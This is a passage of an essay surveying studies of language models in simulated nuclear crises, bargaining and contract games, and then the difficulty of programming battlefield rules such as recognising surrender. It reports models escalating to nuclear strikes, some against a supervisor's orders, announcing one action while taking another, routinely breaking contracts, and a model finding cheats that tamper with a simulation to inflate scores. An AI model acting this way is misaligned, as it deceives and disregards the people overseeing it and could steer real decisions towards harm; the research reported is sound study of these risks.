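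The loser could also accept defeat for now and build better robots. To prevent this, the winner would be tempted to destroy the loser's factories. This would not have to kill anyone if robots also ran the factories, but a determined government could still refuse to hand over the territory. Gartzke thinks the winner would then have to threaten people.

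## How AI systems behave in simulated crises and negotiations

Bargaining theory describes machines that calculate perfectly. Large language models are the closest thing to a negotiating machine that anyone can test today, and researchers have put many of them in charge of imaginary countries and businesses.

The first results were discouraging. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, lead invented nations. All five escalated early on, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts, and most of them occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. That year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario considerably affected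 the models' behavior. Those models are now very old, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer ones, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

The most detailed study since then is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while Beta has a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

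A turn works as follows:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicts what its opponent will do.
3. It chooses a signal, which announces what it intends to do, and an action, which may be different.
4. Both actions take effect at once. Neither model sees the other's signal or action until the turn is over.
5. The side that acted more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that gets five points ahead wins outright.

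The models choose from a menu of 30 actions. Payne scores each action from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but does not show the models the scores. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scores 0, all-out conventional war 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. Whenever a model takes any nuclear step, even just announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident makes its action one to three steps more severe. Only that model is told that the escalation was accidental.

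| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it at least threatened the enemy's cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

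At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Payne told Axios that the models "routinely" cross the nuclear threshold (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The 95 per cent figure may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the steps above a limited strike are only threats.

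The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent backed down on the next turn only 27 per cent of the time. The models' announcements were a poor guide to their actions. Claude did what it announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at the nuclear levels it usually took more severe action than it had announced. Gemini did what it announced only half the time overall.

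Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. But these copies found each other's willingness to escalate credible. The theory of commitment depends on credible promises of restraint, and the game gave the models no way to make such promises binding.

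### What a deadline changed

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost to every other model and reached the level of a nuclear strike in only 17 per cent of games. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its matches against other models. It lost all three of its games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

In one of these games, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 of 12. It noted that GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat and suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns against Gemini, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

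Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned its restraint in training, when human raters rewarded harmless answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override it. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The comparison between games with and without deadlines is also flawed because they used different stories. In one game with a deadline, the leader reads that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, that the enemy plans to overthrow the government. Those stories could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even without a time limit. A fair test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

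### How much the rules produced the escalation

No model chose any of the eight actions that involve giving way, which range from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. One of the eight is to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire. The most peaceful action any model took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 45 moves, or 6.9 per cent of the total. Payne calls the pattern "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

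The way the game decides who wins makes this less puzzling. Suppose both sides are fighting a full-scale conventional war, which scores 80, and one proposes a ceasefire, which scores −15. If the other side keeps fighting that turn, it gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two scores, which is 95. The models could not see these scores, but they could see who had gained territory in earlier turns.

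The final result also depends only on territory. Fighting wears down both armies, but those losses don't reduce what the winner gains. An all-out nuclear attack counts as mutual destruction only if both sides launch one in the same turn, so a side that launches alone can win. If losses from war don't count, Fearon's bargaining range disappears and there is nothing to negotiate. Payne's models also had no way to propose a division of the territory. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about whether AI systems would find a settlement when one exists.

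The scenarios also push players towards force. In the one about an imminent nuclear attack, players read that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In a contest over minerals, whoever holds more territory at the deadline gets everything. The leader of Beta has a high tolerance for risk and a reputation for dramatic gestures. A model that escalates under these instructions may just be playing the role it was given.

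Payne replies that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. Each model played both countries and kept its own style in each, and two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The instructions therefore did not determine everything, but these results don't show how often the models would have escalated under neutral instructions.

A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the simulation's use of accidents, which could only make an action more severe. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. The post is right that these two cases do not show GPT-5.2 was willing to destroy cities, though it had chosen a final warning before such an attack in one and multiple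 tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

The post also reports that even the most aggressive model took actions at the level of a nuclear strike or above in at most 11 per cent of its moves. This is compatible with the figure of 95 per cent of games because the average game lasted about 16 turns. A player with an independent 11 per cent chance of such an action on each turn would take at least one in 1 − 0.89¹⁶, or about 85 per cent, of 16-turn games. Even an adviser that is usually restrained therefore has many chances to recommend a disastrous action during a long crisis.

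### Replies and runs with later models

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame about a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

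League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets. Others blame the models' training data, which contain far more writing about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson do not claim to have settled the matter, because they ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the menu that Payne used. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the goals and the menu separately. These runs would cost little, and Payne's results are hard to interpret without them.

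If League and Dawson are right, that is troubling for negotiating machines, because a government would normally give such a machine a goal, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the opponent. They gave eight models 76 short crisis scenarios and asked what a real nuclear-armed state should do. The models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. They chose nuclear threat or use in 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of their answers, with both the lowest and highest rates coming from Chinese developers' models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but only in 1.9 per cent of its answers. It also chose no escalation most often, at 58 per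 cent.

These models look much more cautious than Payne's, partly because each answer was a single decision. If two players each had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns, at least one would do so in about 46 per cent of games. Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the question added that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often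 when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. A leader who consulted such a model once would have little idea how it would answer a differently worded question.

Newer models are still sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight models tested escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. The increase was only 0.015 on the study's scale for Claude Opus 4.7, the least aggressive model, but much larger for Kimi.

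### What a simulated crisis can show

A language model suffers no loss when its city is destroyed in a simulation. Payne suggests that human reluctance to use nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may not share this fear. But models may also behave differently in a game they can win or lose than they would if real people could die. The games cannot distinguish between these explanations, because when a model recognises that it is playing a game, its behaviour does not show how it would act if real people could die.

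Nobody can check the results against real nuclear wars between great powers either, since there have been none. Historical crises are an imperfect substitute. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was reproducing history instead of responding to the situation. Running the game thousands of times would not reveal a fault like this, because every run would share it.

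Simulations are better at exposing weaknesses than at proving safety, because peaceful games, however many, can't cover every situation, and a single attack in a plausible one shows that a machine's restraint has limits. Judged only by its games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 would have seemed reliably cautious, but a dozen games with deadlines were enough to refute that.

The results are also more relevant to AI as an adviser than as a commander. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence those decisions by selecting which options a tired leader sees. None of these games tests how people respond to a model's advice.

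### Attack or wait

Simpler games make it easier to see what causes a conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a game in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends when either agent attacks, or after ten periods of peace. The payoffs rank as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing, but both do better with peace than with a mutual attack.

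Chupilkin tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran 80 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents that do not know how long the game will last | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents that know there are exactly ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents that can send each other messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

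If both agents know that the game ends after the tenth period, each should attack in that period because there is no future peace to protect. Both know this, so they should attack in the ninth period instead, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The models often used this argument in their private reasoning, although they waited 1.7 periods on average before acting on it. GPT-5.2's behaviour under Payne's deadlines fits the same pattern.

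War is more common among three agents partly because a third agent is one more that might attack. If each agent attacked independently with a probability of 41 per cent, war would break out in 65 per cent of two-agent games and 79 per cent of three-agent games. The agents attacked at the same time more often than they would have if they acted independently, so the added chance of an attack probably explains only part of the increase. Chupilkin also found that the agents' reasoning in three-agent games focused more on striking first and on their own vulnerability.

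More surprisingly, the rate of war fell by more than a third when the agents could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding and such talk changes nothing in Fearon's model. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity. But an agent can read the other's message only in the following period, and nearly all the wars broke out in the first period, so the content of the messages cannot explain most of the drop. Knowing that they could talk seems to have made the agents less likely to attack, perhaps because it made the game look like one about cooperation. If so, the benefit might disappear against an opponent that knew this and attacked at once.

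Models from different developers may also respond very differently to such opponents. Payne describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents.

### Bargaining with enforceable contracts

In these war games a model could threaten or attack but could not make a deal that anyone would enforce. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested what happens when models can make enforceable deals. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player gets 20 points for reaching the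 goal, plus 5 for every chip it has left, but gets nothing if it does not reach the goal.

In one version of the game, the players can trade chips. In another, they can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and either can break its promise. The second version recreates the commitment problem on a small scale, because one player may have to help before it gets anything back.

Suppose Red can reach the goal alone in six moves but Blue needs one red chip. Without a deal, Red scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 and Blue scores nothing. If Red uses a red chip to cover one of Blue's moves, Red drops to 65 and Blue gets 75. Blue could offer Red 10 of those points, which would leave Red with 75 and Blue with 65. Both would be better off, but once Blue has reached the goal, it has no reason to hand over the points. If Red expects this, it refuses to help and Blue can't reach the goal.

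Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate a contract before the game starts, and tried three kinds. In the first, a computer program transfers chips automatically when a player reaches an agreed square, and a player that cannot supply a promised chip scores zero. In the second, the contract stays in ordinary language, and a separate language model reads the negotiation each turn and decides whether the deal covers the move. The third transfers points at the end of the game, as in Blue's offer to Red.

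The six models tested did poorly on boards where one player needed help and the other did not. Contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did, which supports the theory's claim that players who can bind themselves can make deals that would otherwise fail. But the gain depends on an outside program or judge that both players must obey, and hostile states have no such enforcer. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, so the results do not show whether a cautious model could strike a good bargain with a ruthless one.

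### Bargaining when nobody enforces the deal

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) let the players decide whether to keep their word. Their simulation, ContractSim, has a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks. Prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing, and the supplier knows more about these risks than the customer.

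When there was little uncertainty, the models negotiated efficient contracts. In one setting with high uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Unless the prompt told them to, the models also failed to add clauses for what should happen if something went wrong, such as food spoiling. A peace treaty has to hold up through events that are much harder to foresee.

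The models even did worse than a simple concession rule in that setting. At time t, with a deadline of T, the rule accepts any offer worth at least

floor + (opening target − floor) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β)),

where the floor is what the negotiator would get without a deal and β sets how quickly it gives way. Suppose the opening target is 100 and the floor is 50. With β = 1 the rule will accept 75 at half-time, and with β = 0.5 it holds out for 87.5. The rule also considers the promises each side would have to keep and ignores contracts that break its own constraints. Like Zeuthen's rule, it needs no gift for language.

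The models were even worse at keeping contracts. They broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of runs, and did so consistently even when the contracts became easier to fulfil. Telling them not to break contracts, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent but also significantly reduced their earnings.

That reduction gives their owners a reason to leave the instruction out, or to delete it after a rival has inspected the machine. Even at a breach rate of 2.8 per cent, a machine carrying out 25 separate agreements would break at least one about half the time, if the breaches were independent.

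### Peace between copies of one program

A language model can also write a program that plays on its behalf. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had models write such programs for two ten-player games. In Gathering, players collect apples and can shoot a beam that temporarily removes a rival. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which puts the cleaner at a disadvantage but helps everyone. Each model revises its program three times, using feedback on how it performed.

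The table shows the total reward that all ten players earned per step, averaged over several runs.

| Who wrote the program | Gathering | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with the rule "go to the nearest apple" | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Nobody: the players learned by trial and error | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 3.71 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised after seeing the average reward | 4.58 | 1.79 |
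| Gemini 3.1 Pro, also shown measures of equality, sustainability and peace | 4.59 | 2.75 |

The extra measures helped in Cleanup because the average reward can be low for opposite reasons. If too few players clean, the apples stop growing, and if too many do, they waste effort. The reward alone doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. With the extra measures, the models wrote programs that sent more players to clean as the river got dirtier. In Gathering, their programs divided the orchard into territories, and no player fired. Programs based on the reward alone tended to include elaborate combat routines that wasted moves.

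This is the most peaceful result in any of these experiments, but the territories hold because all ten players ran the same program and so respect the same borders. Two hostile governments would each write their own program, and either could gain by sending its players into the other's orchard. Gallego's programs did not need to check whom they were facing, unlike the programs that read each other's code.

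Gallego also prompted another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for ways to cheat. It found five, all of which worked by tampering with the simulation. Some raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measures of fairness and peace, so anyone who chose a program by its scores alone would have picked one that cheated.

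## Why hand-written rules fail in situations nobody listed

Gallego's programs kept the peace in a simulated orchard, where they were given the exact position of every apple and every player. A programmer writing rules for a battlefield has no such information, which makes even the rules that every army accepts hard to program. One of these is "do not fire on a soldier who is surrendering". It is short and has been law for more than a century, so it should be one of the easiest parts of a peaceful robot's program to write.

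### From a sentence to a line of code

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* proposes a three-stage test. The soldier must do something that clearly shows he has stopped fighting, the other side must be in a position to notice it, and he must submit to his captors without conditions. A programmer has to replace a word like "clearly", which lawyers can interpret, with something a sensor can measure.

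Suppose the robot's camera software can find a human body and estimate where the wrists and shoulders are. A programmer's first rule for recognizing surrender might be "if both wrists stay above the shoulders for two seconds, hold fire". The rule requires two seconds because people also raise their arms to throw things or climb a wall. The programmer then tries the rule on some likely cases.

| What happens | Repair to the rule | Whom the repair gets wrong |
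|---|---|---|
| A soldier raises both hands, but one of them holds a radio | Require empty hands | A man waving a white shirt |
| A man waves a white shirt | Allow white cloth | The same man at night, when a heat-sensing camera shows no colour |
| Smoke hides a soldier's hands | Hold fire until the hands are visible | Troops attacking behind their own smoke |
| A wounded man cannot lift his arms | Hold fire on anyone lying still | A sniper |
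| A sniper lies still beside his rifle | Fire if there is a weapon within reach | The wounded man, whose own rifle is probably beside him |
| A soldier pretends to surrender, then shoots | Ignore later surrenders by his unit | His comrades who really do surrender, whom the law still protects |

Each repair fixes a real fault but adds a new term, such as "within reach", that needs its own definition and has its own exceptions. The pretended surrender is worse than the other cases because the enemy produces it on purpose. Lawyers call this perfidy, and it is a crime largely because it makes genuine surrenders dangerous to accept. A human sergeant who has seen it happen still takes prisoners, but he shouts at the next group to come forward one at a time with their jackets off, and watches how they do it. A programmer could write a rule for that, but it would have to cover men who do not understand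 the order, cannot hear it, or have a broken leg.

Better sensors would solve some of these cases, but not the one with the radio. Even with a clear image of the radio, the robot would still have to determine whether the man was calling in artillery or telling his commander that he had given up.

When sensors make mistakes, the programmer has to balance the risk of killing soldiers who are surrendering against the risk of sparing soldiers who are still fighting. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of real surrenders and wrongly classifies 5 per cent of soldiers who are still fighting as surrendering. If one soldier in 100 is surrendering, then out of 10,000 soldiers the robot spares 95 of the 100 who are surrendering and 495 of the 9,900 who are not. More than four-fifths of the soldiers it spares are still fighting. If the army required stronger evidence of surrender, the robot might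 spare only 50 soldiers who are still fighting, but it might also spare only 70 who are surrendering, and so kill 30 of them instead of 5. The programmer has to choose a threshold, but no further fact about surrender can settle which one is right.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, treats recognising surrender as a hard problem for robots, starting with perception. The title echoes a scene in the film *RoboCop* in which a police robot orders a man to drop his gun, then shoots him after he has dropped it. Sparrow thinks a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may still be acceptable if its target has very little time to surrender between launch and impact, just as nobody expects a bullet to turn back. He expects more controversy over weapons that are highly autonomous or operate for long periods after launch. A robot soldier on patrol belongs to that group.

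### A million combinations

The cases in the table already involve about ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the hands are up, whether they are visible and whether a weapon is near. A realistic rule base would need more. Twenty such conditions can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and each additional condition doubles that number. A military lawyer who reviewed one combination a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to finish the combinations of twenty conditions.

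Programmers do not have to write a million rules, because a rule that mentions only three of the conditions applies whatever the other 17 are, and so covers 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations. Rule bases would be impossible without this shortcut, but it means that programmers also make decisions about situations they may never have considered. For example, the rule "if the hands are up, empty and visible, hold fire" still applies when a comrade is aiming a rifle from behind the man with his hands up.

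Testers can reduce the work by checking conditions in small groups, since most software faults involve only a few conditions at once. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a lawyer could review in a few days. A mathematical proof could cover all of the roughly one million combinations. Both methods are worth using, but they cover only the twenty conditions that somebody wrote down. If the rule base has no condition for "wearing an explosive vest", checking those twenty will not reveal the gap.

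### The exceptions that nobody can finish listing

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem. He illustrated it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Anyone who tries the puzzle makes unstated assumptions, such as that the boat has oars and doesn't leak, and that there is no bridge half a mile upstream. Adding these assumptions to the puzzle would not help much, because a determined critic can always think of another way for the crossing to go wrong.

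McCarthy's remedy, published in 1980, was to let a program assume that nothing is abnormal unless its facts imply otherwise. The surrender rule then becomes "a soldier with raised, empty hands is surrendering, unless something is abnormal". The programmer lists the abnormal cases separately, and so can add an exception without rewriting the rule. The method also improves on ordinary logic, in which a new fact can never cancel a conclusion. If the robot detects a wire running from the soldier's jacket, it can withdraw its conclusion that he is surrendering.

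Programmers still have to list the exceptions, because the program treats any exception they didn't think of as absent. It therefore draws its conclusion just as firmly in a trap as in an honest surrender. Assuming that unlisted exceptions are absent is reasonable in a river-crossing puzzle, where no opponent is looking for them. But an enemy who captures a robot, or just watches several for a month, can work out which exceptions the programmers missed.

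### Keeping track of what has not changed

A related difficulty is working out what stays the same after an action. Suppose the soldier puts down his rifle. Under one of the robot's rules, whoever puts something down is no longer holding it. In standard logic, nothing else follows from this rule, so the robot cannot conclude that the soldier is still wounded, that his comrade is still armed, or that the hospital behind them is still a hospital.

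McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this in 1969 and named it the frame problem. The obvious solution is to write a statement for each combination of an action and a fact it does not change. With 50 kinds of action and 200 kinds of fact, that could require up to 10,000 statements.

The shortcut of assuming as little change as possible would not make a weapon safer, because it can lead a program to the wrong conclusion. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed the problem in 1987 with an example in which someone loads a gun, waits a moment and fires at a man. We expect the man to die, which is one change. But the logic of the time also allowed the gun to somehow become unloaded during the wait and the man to survive, which involves just as few changes.

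Logicians did solve this part of the problem. Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 uses one statement for each fact, listing everything that can make it true or false. For the rifle, it would look like this:

*After an action, the soldier is holding the rifle if and only if the action was picking it up, or he was already holding it and the action was not putting it down.*

Two hundred facts then need about 200 statements instead of 10,000, and the gun stays loaded during the wait, because waiting is not on the list of things that unload a gun. Researchers also found ways to handle many indirect effects, such as the grenade in the soldier's pocket moving with him when he walks away.

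Reiter's method still depends on a complete list of causes. If the programmer forgot that a comrade might snatch the rifle or a blast might knock it away, the robot will still treat the soldier as armed after either happens. The list can be complete in a closed setting such as chess, but the qualification problem returns on a battlefield.

Many philosophers also use "frame problem" for the broader question of how a machine can tell which facts matter without first examining them all. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on it too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third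 robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it is still working through thousands of irrelevant ones. Reiter's statements would save the second robot some work, but they do not identify which facts are relevant.

When men with raised hands approach a soldier, he seems to notice the few things that matter without checking everything else. If he could explain how he does this, a programmer could make a robot do the same.

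### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi also worked out the rule by which a cyclist stays upright. For a given tilt, the cyclist steers into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not know this rule, and learning it would not teach a beginner to ride. Asimov's cotton buyers, who grade a bale by its feel, have the same kind of knowledge.

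The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into an argument against the artificial intelligence of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow rules and experts mostly do not. In one of their examples, American Air Force instructors taught student pilots a fixed order for looking at the instruments and believed that they used it themselves. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in a flight simulator, they found that the instructors did not follow that order. Where they looked varied with the situation and did not seem to follow any rule.

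This finding complicates any plan to build a rule base by interviewing experts. A veteran may sense that something is wrong with a group of surrendering men from how far apart they stand or where they are looking. But if a programmer asks for her rule, she may well give the one in the manual, and the program will then leave out the cues she actually uses.

Dreyfus's argument is much stronger against written rules than against machines in general. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves, without a grandmaster's intuition. Learned policies now recognise faces, although nobody has written down how. An engineer could train a neural network to recognise raised hands and write the remaining rules by hand, a split already used in driving software. This would deal with some of what the veteran cannot explain, but one of the conditions in the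 rule base would then be the output of a system whose mistakes nobody could predict by reading it.

### Arkin's governor and what goes into it

Some people who know these difficulties still think that programmers can code the law of war. Arkin, whose proposal for law-abiding robot soldiers is the best known, built a prototype with colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the weapons, and can veto any attack. It works as follows:

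1. Sensors, maps and mission orders supply information. Each possible target gets a label, such as "combatant", and a figure for how certain the label is. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not fire.
2. The program turns this information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the authorised zone".
3. It checks these against a list of prohibitions. Those from the law of war apply to every mission, and two people must authorise any change to them. Others come from the orders for a particular mission. One match is enough to block the attack.
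4. It checks whether any order requires an attack. If none does, the robot does not fire.
5. It then tries different weapons and release points, looking for the combination that would harm the fewest civilians and buildings. If even this would do too much damage, it blocks the attack.

In one simulated test, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The soldiers are in an authorised zone, but the governor blocks the attack because attacking targets near cultural landmarks is prohibited. In another test, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor finds a place to drop a bomb without damaging either building, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

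The governor handles missing rules better than a simple list of prohibitions would. It allows an attack only if an order requires it and no prohibition forbids it, so it doesn't fire in a situation that matches no rule. But the broader the orders are, the weaker this protection is. The order in the convoy test is "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which also covers a convoy of soldiers driving over to surrender. Only a prohibition written for such a case would save them.

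If a target has "surrendered", the prototype treats him as a non-combatant and asks friendly forces to take him prisoner. But before the program can apply that label, something must interpret signals like the radios, smoke and white shirts in the table. Arkin and his colleagues describe accurate discrimination between targets, despite the confusion of war, as a major assumption of their research. Their tests therefore support only the claim that programmers can write a prohibition once something else has correctly labelled the facts.

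Arkin told Weng in an interview for the website Robohub that the logic does not have to be deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases. That is fair for a hospital marked on a map, but even the law on hospitals, which is among the clearest parts of the law of war, has exceptions that have their own exceptions. A hospital loses its protection if the enemy uses it to do harm, but only after a warning, which must usually include a reasonable time limit. Weapons taken from the wounded do not count as harmful use.

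The armed forces may never have adopted the governor. When the technology writer Hyman asked, Arkin said he did not know whether the Defense Department would use it, and that researchers in his position get little or no feedback after they hand in a project.

### Is the law already a program?

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh makes a more ambitious argument in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (2014). He observes that people spend much of their moral and legal lives trying to make themselves follow rules, and do it badly because they are biased, tired or weak-willed. In his view, robots have none of these failings, so handing the law to them would perfect the rule of law. He adds that armies already divide the work, so a private does not have to master all of morality or law, and neither does a robot doing a private's job.

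MacIntosh applies this to civil wars. When an outside power arms one side, its allies may use the weapons for revenge. He thinks that if it instead sent robots programmed to be more temperate, they might spare more lives and interrupt the cycle of revenge. This is one of the few arguments for robot soldiers that concerns how long peace lasts as well as conduct in battle. But it assumes that the outside power is impartial and that its robots can tell fighters from civilians in another country's civil war.

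He concedes that the hardest things to automate are low-level skills that people share with animals, such as recognising what is around them, and he thinks law and morality are easier. The surrender rule suggests that the two cannot be separated so neatly. Deciding what a raised radio means involves both seeing and interpreting the law, so a robot with separate "perception" and "law" modules would need to use both.

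At the end of the paper, MacIntosh has second thoughts. He suggests that law may be less like a machine's rules and more like a continuing argument over what ambiguous rules mean and how they apply. He thinks machines could still take part, since judges can defend many readings of the same case and the law accepts any of several plausible ones. A machine that adjusted a convict's sentence according to a remorse score from one to ten might be crude but good enough.

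Being good enough is a sensible standard for parking fines, which MacIntosh mentions as an easy case, and perhaps for sentencing, where a prisoner can appeal, but a soldier whom a robot has wrongly classified has no appeal. MacIntosh also suggests that where people cannot state their moral knowledge, a robot could learn by copying their reactions. That may be true, but the robot would then be following a learned policy instead of a program that people wrote.

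### Judgement, and the comparison with soldiers

Critics of autonomous weapons focus on two principles. Distinction requires an army to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Both seem to require judgement, and "excessive" has no unit of measurement.

Arkin's prototype handles proportionality with a table. Someone rates the military importance of the target from 1 to 5 and the likely damage to civilians as none, low, medium or high. At level 2 the robot may cause low damage but not medium, and at level 5 it may cause even high damage. The designers call these values purely hypothetical, and better ones are no doubt possible, but the table only moves the judgement to whoever decides that a convoy rates a 2 and that killing the people in a taxi is "low" damage. If the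 passengers in the taxi were on their way to peace talks, that rating would be badly wrong, and nothing in the table would show it.

Arkin replies that robots should be judged against human soldiers, not perfection. He points out that people also find it hard to tell whether a target is legitimate in the confusion of battle, and expects that robots may eventually do it better. For example, a robot can wait when it is unsure because it need not shoot first to protect itself, and it does not get angry when soldiers on its side die. In an American army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, which Arkin has often cited, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

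He also cites the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew expected an attack and mistook the climbing airliner for a diving fighter, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded the climb. Following a simple rule without fear might have saved the aircraft.

Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law of war. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses the objection that machines miss the subtle cues that mark a civilian or a surrendering soldier. It defends autonomous weapons but grants that their limitations are real.

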